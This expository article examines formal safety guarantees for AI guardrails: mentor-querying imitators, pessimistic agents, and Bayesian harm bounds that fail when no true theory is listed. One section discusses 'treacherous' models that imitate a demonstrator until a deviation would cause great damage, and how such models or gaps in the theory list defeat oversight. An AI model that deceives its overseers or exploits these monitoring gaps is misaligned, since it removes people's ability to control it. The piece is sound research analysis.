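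In the restaurant example, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation specifies four features: vegetarian options, a Michelin star, local specialities and photogenic food. For each client, the demonstrator includes each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Each of the program's $3^{12}$ models is one way of setting these twelve probabilities.

By step 1,000 of one run, the program had observed the demonstrator choose for client 2 44 times. In the leading model, the four features had probabilities of 2/3, 1, 1/3 and 1. Every recommendation therefore had to have both a star and photogenic food, which left four combinations of the other two features. With $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, the posteriors that Cohen and colleagues report for that step imply the following probabilities.

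| Vegetarian options | Local specialities | Leading model | Lowest among plausible models |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 12/27 | 3/27 |
| yes | yes | 6/27 | 2/27 |
| no | no | 6/27 | 3/27 |
| no | yes | 3/27 | 2/27 |
| Total | | 1 | 10/27 |

The program would therefore ask with probability 17/27, or about 63 per cent, even though the leading model was far ahead. The strictest alternatives still counted as plausible with posteriors of around $10^{-13}$.

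The program asked the mentor for help less often as it learned. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit over unsuitable recommendations. Clients needed a recommendation at three steps in eight, so the program asked for help with about 4 per cent of recommendations.

### Bounds on queries and on bad events

Let $w$ be the prior of the true demonstrator model and $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of possible actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that

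$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \theta_t^3\Big] \;\le\; \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^3}\Big(\frac{24}{w} + 12\Big).$$

The proof first considers a program that observes all of the demonstrator's actions. A weighted mixture of the top models converges to the truth, and each plausible model makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of such a mixture, so each one converges too. The models then agree, and $\theta$ shrinks fast enough for the sum of its squares to be finite. The imitator observes the demonstrator only when it asks, which happens with probability $\theta$, so each square is multiplied by $\theta$ and the proof bounds the sum of cubes instead.

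If the sum of cubes is finite, the program must ask the mentor less and less often, but the total number of queries can still grow without limit. For example, if $\theta_t$ were $1/\sqrt{t}$, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the program would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and never stop asking.

The limit is also very high. Because $\alpha$ must be smaller than $w$, the limit grows at least as fast as $1/w^4$ as $w$ shrinks, so halving the prior of the true model multiplies the limit by at least 16. In the restaurant example, the limit is about $2 \times 10^{50}$, although the sum could not exceed 32,768 even if the program asked at every step. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on $w$ a weakness and don't know whether a better bound is possible.

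The safety result compares the program with the demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator would take an action with probability $p$. While the true model is plausible, the program chooses that action itself with probability at most $p$. It may also ask the demonstrator, who then takes the action with probability $p$. This adds $\theta p$, so the total is at most $(1+\theta)p$. If the demonstrator would never take the action, $p$ is zero, so the program never takes it either.

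Over a whole run these factors multiply, but their product is at most $e$ raised to the sum of the $\theta$s. If that sum never exceeded 5, an event with a one-in-a-million chance under the demonstrator would have a chance of at most about 150 in a million under the program, plus the chance that the true model ever drops out of the plausible set, which is at most $\alpha/w$. This assumes that an action has the same effect whoever chooses it.

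The bound on cubes doesn't limit the sum of the $\theta$s, so the theorem that Cohen and colleagues prove is weaker. For a very unlikely event, their bound over $t$ steps is roughly

$$\frac{t^2 s}{\big(\ln(1/p)\big)^3},$$

where $p$ is now the probability of the event under the demonstrator and $s$ is the limit on the sum of cubes. The bound tends to zero as $p$ does, but slowly. Going from $p = 10^{-1000}$ to $10^{-2000}$ divides it by only 8. For a full run of the restaurant example, it exceeds 1 for every event with a probability above $10^{-10^{19}}$, so it has no practical use there. The program's good record in the example is a result of the simulation, and the theorem does not explain it.

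### How many questions would a real system ask?

The lead author, posting as michaelcohen (2021), presented the result on the AI Alignment Forum in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The inner alignment problem is the risk that training selects a model with goals of its own. Such a "treacherous" model might imitate the demonstrator perfectly until a wrong prediction would do great damage. The program asks for help when plausible models disagree, so a treacherous model can't cause that damage alone as long as the true model is also plausible.

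The researcher Paul Christiano replied with a hard case, which *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* sets out in full. A learner has $N$ equally probable models of a human and faces $N$ decisions. At each decision, one model's prediction differs from all the others'. That prediction is wrong at all but one decision, where it comes from the true model and following the majority would be catastrophic. The learner can't tell which decision that is, so it has to ask every time. It therefore makes $N$ queries, which is the reciprocal of the true model's prior probability. Christiano thought this prior was probably below $2^{-10^{14}}$ for a realistic model of a human.

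Cohen accepted the logic but found the case far-fetched. Most models of a human would fail to predict even one paragraph of ordinary text, so he expected each early observation to eliminate at least half of the weight on wrong models. Only models that predict well would remain, and he thought the weight of treacherous models relative to the true one would matter most from then on.

Kosoy sketched a scheme whose number of queries depends on that ratio. It assumes that the human's choices and the models are deterministic, there are two possible actions, the true model has a prior of at least $d$, and treacherous models have a combined prior of at most $m$. The learner discards every model with a prior below $d$, and removes others when their predictions are wrong. For each action, it adds up the priors of the remaining models that predict it. If one action's total is higher by more than $m$,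 treacherous models can't account for the whole difference, so the learner takes that action. It also acts if the remaining models all agree, and otherwise it asks the human. At first, each query eliminates about half of the remaining prior weight. Once about $m$ is left, each query eliminates at least one model with a prior of $d$ or more. The learner therefore makes on the order of $\log(1/m) + m/d$ queries in total.

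If $m$ is $2^{-20}$ and $d$ is $2^{-30}$, that is roughly a thousand queries. Christiano agreed that the scheme settled the question for deterministic humans, but expected the number of queries to depend on the square of $m/d$ for humans whose choices are partly random. He also gave a significant probability to $m/d$ being at least $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$). He argued that if a model takes a trillion bits to describe, it would not be surprising for the intended model to need 100 bits more than a treacherous one.

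Cohen guessed the opposite. A treacherous model has to predict what the human would do and also decide when to deviate, so he reasoned that the part that predicts the human should be simpler than the whole model. Christiano answered that a part can be more complex than the whole, because a short program can generate a much longer one and then run it.

They also disagreed about timing. Cohen expected many treacherous models to deviate at the same especially valuable moments, when one query would expose them all. Christiano replied that if there are a billion competent treacherous models and the learner can make only a billion queries, the damage will be at least that of the billionth-best opportunity. The disagreement still depends mainly on the ratio $m/d$, which both could only guess at.

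In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) later rejected six arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction, one of which comes from Christiano (2016).

### What a mentor can't provide

All these results assume that the mentor is worth following. The imitator's safety theorem only compares the imitator with the demonstrator, so if the demonstrator often causes accidents, the theorem gives no reason to expect fewer from the imitator. For the pessimistic agent, even one mistake by the mentor can matter. If a doctor gives a dangerous drug and the patient happens to recover, the observed reward is above zero, which rules out the theory $\tau_E$ for that drug. The precedent theorem then no longer protects against the agent giving the drug, although other theories may still predict a poor result.

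Safety also depends on what people ask the mentor to do. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may not recognise that a series of actions leads to a critical failure, even if the mentor would never take those actions. A doctor who chooses the treatment herself therefore provides more safety than one who only approves or rejects the AI system's proposals, though choosing takes more of her time.

Waiting for an answer can be dangerous too. Kosoy's scheme assumes that asking never makes safe behaviour unsafe, and she said people should question this. Christiano worried about many systems stopping to ask at once. A hospital with one senior doctor on call would have this problem if a new disease made every ward's guardrail refuse at the same time.

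Finally, a mentor can't demonstrate what no human knows how to do, and a program that imitates a mentor is limited by design to roughly what the mentor would do. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing the principle in its title with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The new principle is stricter when a program is unsure what its mentor would do, because it also rules out actions that the mentor might not take.

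The pessimistic agent has more freedom, and Cohen and Hutter prove that it can outperform its mentor in a simple case. The mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, and heads earns twice as much as tails. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time, however high $\beta$ is. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a 99 per cent pessimistic agent should also beat humans at harder tasks, because people often fail to exploit patterns that their evidence makes 99 per cent certain. But in the example above, the precedent theorem required $1-\beta$ to be about $4 \times 10^{-17}$. An agent that cautious might ignore a pattern that is only 99 per cent certain, and it would probably still leave the first use of any new drug to a doctor.

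## When no theory under consideration is true

Both bounds on harm and the results about mentors assume realizability, meaning that the true theory is on the list and has a positive prior. A theory covers harm as well as observations, so one theory on the list must be right about both. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds depend on this assumption.

| Result | Step that needs the true theory |
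|---|---|
| Posterior of the true theory tends to 1 (i.i.d. data) | Only a positive prior guarantees that the true theory isn't one of the exceptions that Doob's theorem allows. |
| Product rule | The highest product is at least the true theory's product only if the true theory is among those compared. |
| Floor under the posterior (sequential data) | The real probabilities of the next observation cancel only if they are the theory's own. |
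| Strong bound | $\alpha$ must be below $\delta$ times the true theory's prior, which is impossible if that prior is zero. |

The third step fails, for example, when a coin is fair but the only two theories under consideration give heads probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If each theory has a posterior of one half, the reciprocal $W$ of the first theory's posterior is 2. Heads would lower $W$ to 1.67 and tails would raise it to 2.5, so its expected value after the toss is 2.08. Because $W$ rises in expectation, Ville's inequality no longer limits how high it can go.

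### A fair coin and two biased ones

Bengio and colleagues use such a pair of coins to show that the posterior may never settle. The fair coin can even be on the list, as long as its prior is zero. With equal priors for 0.6 and 0.4, each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5. The odds therefore depend only on how many more heads than tails have come up:

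$$\ln \frac{P(\tau_{0.6} \mid z_{1:t})}{P(\tau_{0.4} \mid z_{1:t})} = (\text{heads} - \text{tails}) \times \ln 1.5.$$

For a fair coin, this difference is a random walk with no drift, and it is typically about $\sqrt{t}$ in size after $t$ tosses. After 100 tosses, a difference of 10 gives one theory odds of 58 to 1. After 10,000 tosses, a difference of 100 gives odds of about $4 \times 10^{17}$ to 1. Chance alone determines which theory is ahead, and the lead keeps changing. With probability 1, each theory's posterior comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 infinitely often.

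A guardrail with $\alpha = 0.001$ would ignore one of the theories whenever the other was ahead by 18 or more tosses. Suppose the probability of harm from some action is 0.9 under the first theory and 0.001 under the second. With a rejection threshold of 0.01, the guardrail would reject the same action during some long stretches and allow it during others.

### The closest theory

Two false theories are usually not equally far from the truth. If $D(\tau^* \,\|\, \tau)$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth to a theory, also called relative entropy, then each i.i.d. observation changes the log odds of theory A against theory B by an average of

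$$D(\tau^* \,\|\, \tau_B) - D(\tau^* \,\|\, \tau_A).$$

The theory with the smaller divergence therefore gains on the other. The two biased coins both have a divergence of 0.0204 nats, so neither gains on average, and any shift between them is due to chance.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions nearly all of the posterior probability ends up in a particular set of theories, which Berk named the asymptotic carrier. This set can contain more than one theory, and the posterior may never converge within it.

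Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extend the theory to models with infinitely many parameters. They prove that the posterior concentrates around the theory with the smallest divergence from the truth under two main conditions, which are that the prior gives enough weight to theories that are almost as close and that the model isn't too complex. In one reassuring example, an analyst estimating a curve wrongly assumes that the errors around it follow a normal distribution. The posterior can still find the right curve, because the closest theory contains that curve even though it has the wrong error distribution.

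Bengio and colleagues point out that their i.i.d. convergence result can be adapted in the same way, by replacing the true theory with the set of closest theories. The proof of the product rule still works, but it establishes only that the estimate is eventually at least as high as the harm probability given by the most probable of the closest theories. If that theory underestimates the probability of harm, the estimate can also be too low.

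More data generally won't correct for a misspecified model. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, contrasts this with a badly chosen prior, whose influence fades as data accumulate if the model has finitely many parameters. Under misspecification, the posterior still narrows around the parameter value that brings the model closest to the truth, but its width no longer matches the real uncertainty. A range that holds 95 per cent of the posterior may contain even that value much less than 95 per cent of the time.

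### A close theory that underestimates harm

Relative entropy measures how well a theory predicts all the observations together, and a rare harm makes up very little of them. Suppose each observation consists of a toss of a fair coin and a record of whether harm occurred. The true rate of harm is 0.001, and the list contains two theories with equal priors:

- Theory A is right about the coin but puts the rate of harm at 0.00001, which is 100 times too low.
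- Theory B is right about the rate of harm but gives heads a probability of 0.6.

Their divergences from the truth are

$$D(\tau^* \,\|\, \tau_A) = 0.001 \ln\frac{0.001}{0.00001} + 0.999 \ln\frac{0.999}{0.99999} \approx 0.0036,$$

$$D(\tau^* \,\|\, \tau_B) = 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.6} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.4} \approx 0.0204.$$

The log odds of A against B grow by an average of 0.0168 nats per observation. After 1,000 observations, that is 16.8 nats, or odds of about 20 million to 1 in favour of A, the theory that underestimates harm. Chance can change this figure a lot, but B is ahead after 1,000 observations only about 2 per cent of the time.

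With $\alpha = 0.0005$, B typically leaves the plausible set after about 450 observations. The worst-case estimate is then 0.00001, so a guardrail with a limit of 0.0001 would allow an action whose real risk is ten times the limit. A lower $\alpha$ only postpones this failure. With $\alpha = 5 \times 10^{-11}$, B stays in the set for about 1,400 observations.

B would lose to A in the long run even if it put the probability of heads at 0.55. The rarer the harm, the more accurate a theory has to be about everything else to compete with one that underestimates the harm.

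| True rate of harm | Divergence of a theory that puts it 100 times too low (nats) | A theory that is right about harm loses if it puts a fair coin's chance of heads above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0036 | 0.542 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0000036 | 0.5013 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0000000036 | 0.50004 |

In the last row, a theory of a whole hospital or economy would have to predict ordinary events almost perfectly before its accuracy about the catastrophe affected its ranking.

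If harm is common enough and someone records it, comparing the predicted number of cases with the recorded number can reveal the error. Over 3,000 observations, A predicts 0.03 cases of harm and about three occur. The posterior doesn't reveal this error because it only compares theories with one another, and A is the better of the two overall. For a harm that happens once in a billion observations, there would be no cases to check against.

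### When the posterior misses the closest theory

The posterior can also move away from the closest theory. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) shows this in simulations of an ordinary statistical task, fitting a curve to points. In the simplest version, a fair coin determines how each point is generated. On heads, the point's horizontal position is random and its height is zero plus random noise. On tails, the point lies exactly at the origin. The right curve is therefore a flat line at height zero.

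The models are polynomials of degree 0 to 50, and all of them wrongly assume that the noise is equally large everywhere. The simplest model has a substantial prior and contains the flat line, which has the smallest divergence from the truth and makes the best predictions. Yet as the data accumulate, the posterior shifts to increasingly complicated curves that predict badly. The points at the origin cause this failure, even though they lie exactly on the flat line. When Grünwald and van Ommen fit the models without those points, the ordinary posterior does very well.

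This doesn't contradict Kleijn and van der Vaart's theorem, because its conditions do not hold here. Grünwald and van Ommen leave open how often real data behave this way, but they found that giving the data less weight in Bayes' rule largely fixes the problem.

An average of several false theories can predict the data better than any single theory on the list, so the posterior can favour a group of theories that are individually poor. With the biased coins, for example, an equal mixture of the 0.6 and 0.4 theories gives heads a probability of exactly 0.5, though neither theory does. This matters for a guardrail that takes the maximum over plausible theories, because it uses each theory's harm prediction separately, and those predictions can all be too low.

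### A list of every program

The obvious way to defend realizability is to make the list of theories as long as possible. In his February 2024 post, Bengio proposes representing theories as computer programs of any size or form. Programs can represent any computable function, so he is confident that the list includes a correct explanation, or at least one that a human could conceive. He also assumes that the correct theory has a reasonable length and that the data aren't consistently wrong.

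A list that contains the best theory a human could conceive may still not contain a true one, in which case the theorems do not apply. The list of all programs satisfies realizability only if some program gives exactly the right probabilities for the observations and for harm.

Such a list has an advantage even if no theory on it is true. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that Bayesian prediction limits the total loss relative to every theory on the list. If a theory has prior $w$, the posterior average gives the data at least $w$ times the probability that the theory gives them, so the average's total logarithmic loss exceeds the theory's by at most $\ln(1/w)$, however long the sequence.

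But low total loss doesn't imply a good estimate of harm. In the rare-harm example, the average of A and B predicts the observations nearly as well as B or better, but its harm estimate is still about 100 times too low. *Embedded Agency* lists other possible failures without realizability: the posterior may oscillate forever, its probabilities may not be calibrated, and its estimates of unobserved quantities may be bad. These quantities include harm that nobody records.

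### A world that contains the guardrail

Even a list of all programs may leave out the true theory if the world contains the guardrail itself. There are two cases, depending on whether a computer can carry out the guardrail's calculations.

Suppose first that a computer can run the guardrail. Another program can then run the same calculations and always output the bit to which the guardrail gives the lower probability. The guardrail gives each of these bits a probability of at most one half, so it gives the first $n$ bits a probability of at most $2^{-n}$. If the theory "the other program produces these bits" were on the list with prior $w > 0$, the guardrail would have to give them a probability of at least $w$. That is impossible once $2^{-n} < w$, so the theory can't be on the list. Every guardrail that a computer can run therefore omits some theories that a computer can also run. The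 philosopher Hilary Putnam used an argument of this kind against formal theories of induction in 1963.

A guardrail that gave positive weight to every program would avoid that problem, but no program could carry out its calculations. If its decisions affect the data, there may also be no program that can predict the data. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) discusses this problem for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent that considers all computable environments and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is harder to compute than any of the environments it considers, so the process that generates its history of actions and observations is not among them.

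In its original design, AIXI doesn't have to predict its own actions because it treats them as inputs from outside the world. The agent is like a person playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons. A guardrail could similarly take its own decisions as given and predict only what follows from them. This stops working if something in the world depends on how the guardrail reaches its decisions, such as an AI system that learns to predict which proposals the guardrail will accept.

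Wyeth and Hutter also examine a version that predicts its actions and observations together. In their test environment, the agent outputs a 0 or a 1 and receives the same digit back as its reward, a pattern that a person would soon see. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability this version assigns to all the rewards so far tends to zero, so its total prediction error grows without limit. The proof assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence itself. They also show that the agent can learn any deterministic environment if its predictions are rescaled to sum to 1.

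A related difficulty in game theory is the grain-of-truth problem, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed in 1993. Bayesian players in a repeated game can learn to predict one another if each player's prior gives some weight to the strategies that the others use. But each player's best strategy depends on her beliefs about the others, whose strategies depend on their beliefs about her. The list of strategies that the players consider possible therefore has to contain the best responses to beliefs about that same list. For a long time, researchers knew of only small lists with this property, and several proved that no list can have it under various natural conditions.

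*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) constructs a large list of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to every reasonable prior over the list. The construction uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. Its answers are consistent with one another, so a program can use it to predict its own behaviour. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses the same device for agents whose theories describe whole universes, including the agents themselves. It proves that the list of theories can contain both the true universe and all computable ones.

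So a world that contains the reasoner doesn't make realizability impossible in principle. But the construction is much less useful for a guardrail in practice. The oracle is only limit-computable, so a program can produce better and better approximations to its answers but can't determine how good the current one is. Wyeth and Hutter consider the approach excellent but say it is seriously limited because it still assumes unlimited computing power.

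### Can anyone check the assumption?

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an undated draft on the forum LessWrong, argues that realizability is as hard to establish as safety itself. To know that the bound applies, someone would have to verify that the list contains a theory that correctly models every detail of the world relevant to harm. For a system that works in many different settings, the draft considers this equivalent to the original safety problem. It calls the assumption and the guarantee "co-circular". The draft names no author, and an automated filter rejected it under the site's rule against text written with language models.

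The charge of circularity is overstated. It is much easier to know that a list of theories includes the true one than to know which one it is. Doctors might establish that a patient has one of three illnesses and still not know whether a drug is safe for that patient, in which case the bound gives them new information about the risk.

The argument is stronger for an AI system that can act almost anywhere. Nobody has a complete list of theories about the whole world. Data can show that a list is incomplete, if events keep happening that are very unlikely under every theory on it, but can't show that it is complete. A list can pass such tests for years and still be wrong about a harm that hasn't happened yet. Jewson likewise cautions that even some very complex models may be misspecified.

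When the assumption fails, the posterior often moves to the closest theories. The draft's claim that there is no approximately correct fallback is therefore wrong about the posterior, but the rare-harm example shows that it is right about the bound. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem finding bounds that use partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong. Such bounds might remove the need for a single theory that is correct about everything.

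### The chance that the list is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), studied what happens to very small risk estimates when the argument behind them may be flawed. Their test case was the claim that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, was extremely unlikely to cause a catastrophe. An expert who calculates such a probability is really giving the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound. The argument could fail because of a mistake in the theory, the model or the calculation. The overall probability of a disaster $X$ is therefore

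$$P(X) = P(X \mid \text{sound})\,P(\text{sound}) + P(X \mid \text{flawed})\,P(\text{flawed}).$$

For a guardrail, the first term is what the theorems limit. If they apply, the probability of harm over $T$ accepted actions is at most $TC + \delta$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that they don't apply, perhaps because no theory on the list is true, and let $r$ be the probability of harm in that case. Then

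$$P(\text{harm}) \;\le\; (1-\varepsilon)(TC + \delta) + \varepsilon r.$$

A developer who wants at most a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe can make $C$ and $\delta$ tiny, as in the earlier example, but doing so doesn't affect $\varepsilon$, and the theorems don't limit $r$.

| Chance that the theorems don't apply, $\varepsilon$ | Chance of catastrophe in that case, $r$ | Contribution to the total risk, $\varepsilon r$ |
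|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 in a million |

In the second row, a 1 per cent chance that the theorems don't apply adds ten times as much risk as the developer meant to allow in total. That assumes a fairly low $r$, since a flawed argument doesn't make a catastrophe certain and a guardrail with an incomplete list may still block many dangerous actions. But claiming a total risk of one in a million would require evidence that $\varepsilon r$ is at least that small, which the theorems can't provide.

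The formula also shows when a stricter guardrail stops being worthwhile. If $\varepsilon r$ is 1 in 100,000, reducing $TC + \delta$ from one in a million to one in a billion lowers the limit on the total risk by only about 9 per cent. It would also require a much lower $C$ and $\alpha$, so the guardrail would refuse many more safe actions. Adding a second safeguard that relies on a different argument might do more good. If each argument had a 1 per cent chance of being flawed and the flaws were independent, the chance that both were flawed would be 1 in 10,000. A second guardrail that used the same list of theories would not help in this way, because it would lack the same theories as the first.

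## Bounds that assume less than a true theory

In the rare-harm example, theory B was right about the harm but left the plausible set because theory A was right about the coin. Statisticians and engineers have developed several ways to bound a risk when no theory on the list is exactly true. Each replaces realizability with a weaker assumption and gives something up in return.

### Giving the data less weight

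B loses because Bayes' rule takes every observation at full strength. A softened, or tempered, posterior raises the likelihood to a power $\zeta$ between 0 and 1:

$$P_\zeta(\tau \mid D) \;\propto\; P(\tau)\,P_\tau(D)^{\zeta}.$$

A power of 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and a power of 0 leaves the prior unchanged. With a power of one half, 1,000 observations count for as much as 500 normally would.

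A and B diverge from the truth by 0.0036 and 0.0204 nats, so A normally gains an average of 0.0168 nats over B per observation. Softening multiplies this gain by $\zeta$. The table assumes equal priors and a plausibility threshold $\alpha$ of 0.0005.

| Power $\zeta$ | Typical odds of A against B after 1,000 observations | Observations before B leaves the plausible set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 million to 1 | 450 |
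| 0.5 | 4,400 to 1 | 900 |
| 0.1 | 5.4 to 1 | 4,500 |

A fixed power delays B's exit but doesn't prevent it. Choosing the power from the data may not even delay it. Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes method compares several powers and keeps the one whose posteriors best predict each observation from the earlier ones. This helps in their curve-fitting example. In the rare-harm example, A predicts better than B, so SafeBayes would normally leave the power at 1.

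Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, lower the power as data accumulate. They assume that some theory on the list generated a set of ideal data, and that the observations are a slightly corrupted version of it. Their coarsened posterior therefore conditions on the ideal data being close to the observations, in relative entropy, instead of identical to them. Since nobody knows the size of the corruption, they give it an exponential distribution with mean $1/m$. The result is approximately a softened posterior with

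$$\zeta_n = \frac{1}{1 + n/m}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad n\,\zeta_n = \frac{nm}{n+m} < m.$$

However many observations arrive, they never count for more than $m$. With $m = 400$, 1,000 observations count as 286, and the odds of A against B are typically about 120 to 1. As the data grow without limit, the odds approach 830 to 1 and B's posterior approaches about 0.0012, which is above $\alpha$, so B remains plausible.

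Miller and Dunson choose $m$ according to how far corruption might shift the data. In their example, experimenters test whether a success rate is exactly one half, but faults in the experiment have moved the observed rate to 0.51. With enough data, the ordinary posterior rejects one half. To tolerate shifts of about $\varepsilon = 0.02$, they set $m = 1/(2\varepsilon^2) = 1{,}250$, and the coarsened posterior still favours one half. If the observed rate is 0.56, the coarsened posterior also rejects one half, given enough data. In the rare-harm example, $m = 1{,}250$ is too high, because B leaves the plausible set after about 710 observations. B stays permanently only if $m$ is below about 450, which means tolerating shifts of at least 3.3 percentage points.

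With coarsening, a bound on harm doesn't need a true theory on the list, only one that is fairly close to the truth and not too optimistic about harm. For i.i.d. data, Miller and Dunson prove that the coarsened posterior converges to weights proportional to $P(\tau)\,e^{-m D(\tau^* \| \tau)}$. These products add up to at most 1, so a theory with prior $w$ and divergence $d$ has a limiting posterior of at least $w\,e^{-md}$. If this theory does not underestimate the harm and $\alpha$ is below $w\,e^{-md}$, the theory eventually stays in the plausible set, and the worst-case estimate is then at least the true probability of harm. For B, with $m = 400$, any $\alpha$ below 0.00014 is sufficient.

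The drawback is that the coarsened posterior never concentrates, even if a theory on the list is exactly right. A guardrail with $m = 400$ always behaves as if it had fewer than 400 observations, so a false theory that assigns a high probability of harm to a safe action may remain plausible forever.

Softening does preserve the sequential bound if the true theory turns out to be on the list. The ratio of that theory's prior to its softened posterior is

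$$\sum_j P(j)\left(\frac{P_{\tau_j}(z_{1:t})}{P_{\tau^*}(z_{1:t})}\right)^{\zeta} \;\le\; \left(\sum_j P(j)\,\frac{P_{\tau_j}(z_{1:t})}{P_{\tau^*}(z_{1:t})}\right)^{\zeta},$$

where the inequality holds because raising to a power below 1 is a concave function. The sum on the right is the wealth of the gambler who bets against the true theory, and it has a probability of at most $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the softened posterior therefore never falls below $\delta^{\zeta}$ times the prior. For $\delta = 0.05$ and a fixed power of 0.1, this floor is 0.74 times the prior instead of 0.05 times. The operator can raise $\alpha$ almost fifteenfold, which offsets some of the extra caution.

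### A ball around the posterior

A decision maker can also keep the ordinary posterior and ask how much the answer would change if its weights were somewhat wrong. Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, calculate the worst expected loss over every distribution within a fixed relative entropy $\kappa$ of the model. Applied to weights on theories, with harm as the loss, the estimate is

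$$\max_{q}\; \sum_\tau q(\tau)\,h(\tau) \quad\text{subject to}\quad D\big(q \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid D)\big) \le \kappa,$$

where $h(\tau)$ is the harm probability under theory $\tau$. The weights that reach this maximum have a simple form, known as exponential tilting:

$$q(\tau) \;\propto\; P(\tau \mid D)\,e^{\lambda h(\tau)}.$$

The solution uses the value of $\lambda \geq 0$ at which the relative entropy equals $\kappa$. Increasing $\lambda$ moves weight towards theories that predict more harm. For the drug on the ward, a radius of $\kappa = 0.01$ nats gives $\lambda \approx 1.43$, which raises the weight of theory T, the rare condition, from 0.005 to 0.018.

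| Radius $\kappa$ (nats) | Weight of T | Estimated probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | 0.0056 |
| 0.0019 | 0.0099 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| 0.1 | 0.062 | 0.057 |
| 5.3 | 1 | 0.9 |

A radius of 0.0019 brings the estimate to the rejection threshold of 0.01. With a radius of $\ln(1/0.005) \approx 5.3$, the ball includes certainty in T. More generally, a ball of radius $\ln(1/\alpha)$ includes certainty in any theory with a posterior of at least $\alpha$, so its estimate is a valid bound whenever the true theory's posterior is at least $\alpha$.

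No radius can add a missing theory, because giving weight to a theory with a posterior of zero makes the relative entropy infinite. Watson and Holmes recommend defining the ball only on the quantities that affect the loss. In this case, the only such quantity is whether harm occurs. If $p$ is the posterior average, the ball then contains every harm probability $q$ for which

$$q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} \;\le\; \kappa.$$

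The highest such $q$ is a valid bound if the true probability of harm is in the ball, even if every theory on the list is false. In the rare-harm example, the true probability is 0.001, but the average ends up near A's prediction of 0.00001. A radius of 0.0036 nats is just enough to include the true probability.

But the same radius raises an estimate of one in a billion to about 0.0003. A guardrail with a rejection threshold of 0.0001 would refuse an action with that estimate too, so a ball of this size can't certify that a harm is very rare.

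The radius is also hard to choose. Watson and Holmes discuss a proposal by the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent to base the radius on which models a sample of the available size could distinguish. By this standard, a radius of 0.0036 is not excessive for 1,000 observations. If the true rate of harm is 0.001, 1,000 observations contain no harm 37 per cent of the time. A published reply, *Some comments about James Watson's and Chris Holmes' "Approximate Models and Robust Decisions"* (2016), says such balls are too abstract to calibrate easily and suggests that the radius can be set only case by case.

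### The worst case over priors

Engineers who assess safety-critical software often have a test record and a few firm beliefs, but no complete prior. Peter Bishop, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues have developed *conservative Bayesian inference* for this situation. With this method, engineers consider every prior that agrees with their beliefs and report the least favourable result. Its applications include nuclear protection systems and self-driving vehicles.

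*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives the definition. Let $X$ be the unknown probability that the system fails when called upon, and let $\mathcal{D}$ be the set of priors that satisfy the beliefs. After $n$ trials without a failure, the conservative confidence that $X$ is at most $b$ is

$$\inf_{\mathcal{D}}\; P(X \le b \mid n \text{ trials without failure}).$$

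Suppose that the assessor's only belief is that $X$ is at most some small value $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $\theta$, where $\varepsilon$ is below $b$. If the trials are independent, a system with failure probability $x$ passes all of them with probability $(1-x)^n$. The prior that gives the lowest confidence has two features:

- It puts a weight of exactly $\theta$ on $X = \varepsilon$. Of all the values up to $\varepsilon$, this one makes a perfect record least probable.
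- It puts the remaining weight just above $b$. Of all the values that would make the claim false, these make a perfect record most probable.

Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(X \le b \mid n \text{ trials without failure}) \;\ge\; \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}.$$

For example, a hospital might be 90 per cent confident that a new drug causes severe reactions in at most one patient in 10,000. It wants to claim that the rate is at most one in 1,000.

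| Patients treated without a reaction | Lowest confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.957 |
| 3,000 | 0.993 |
| 10,000 | 0.99999 |

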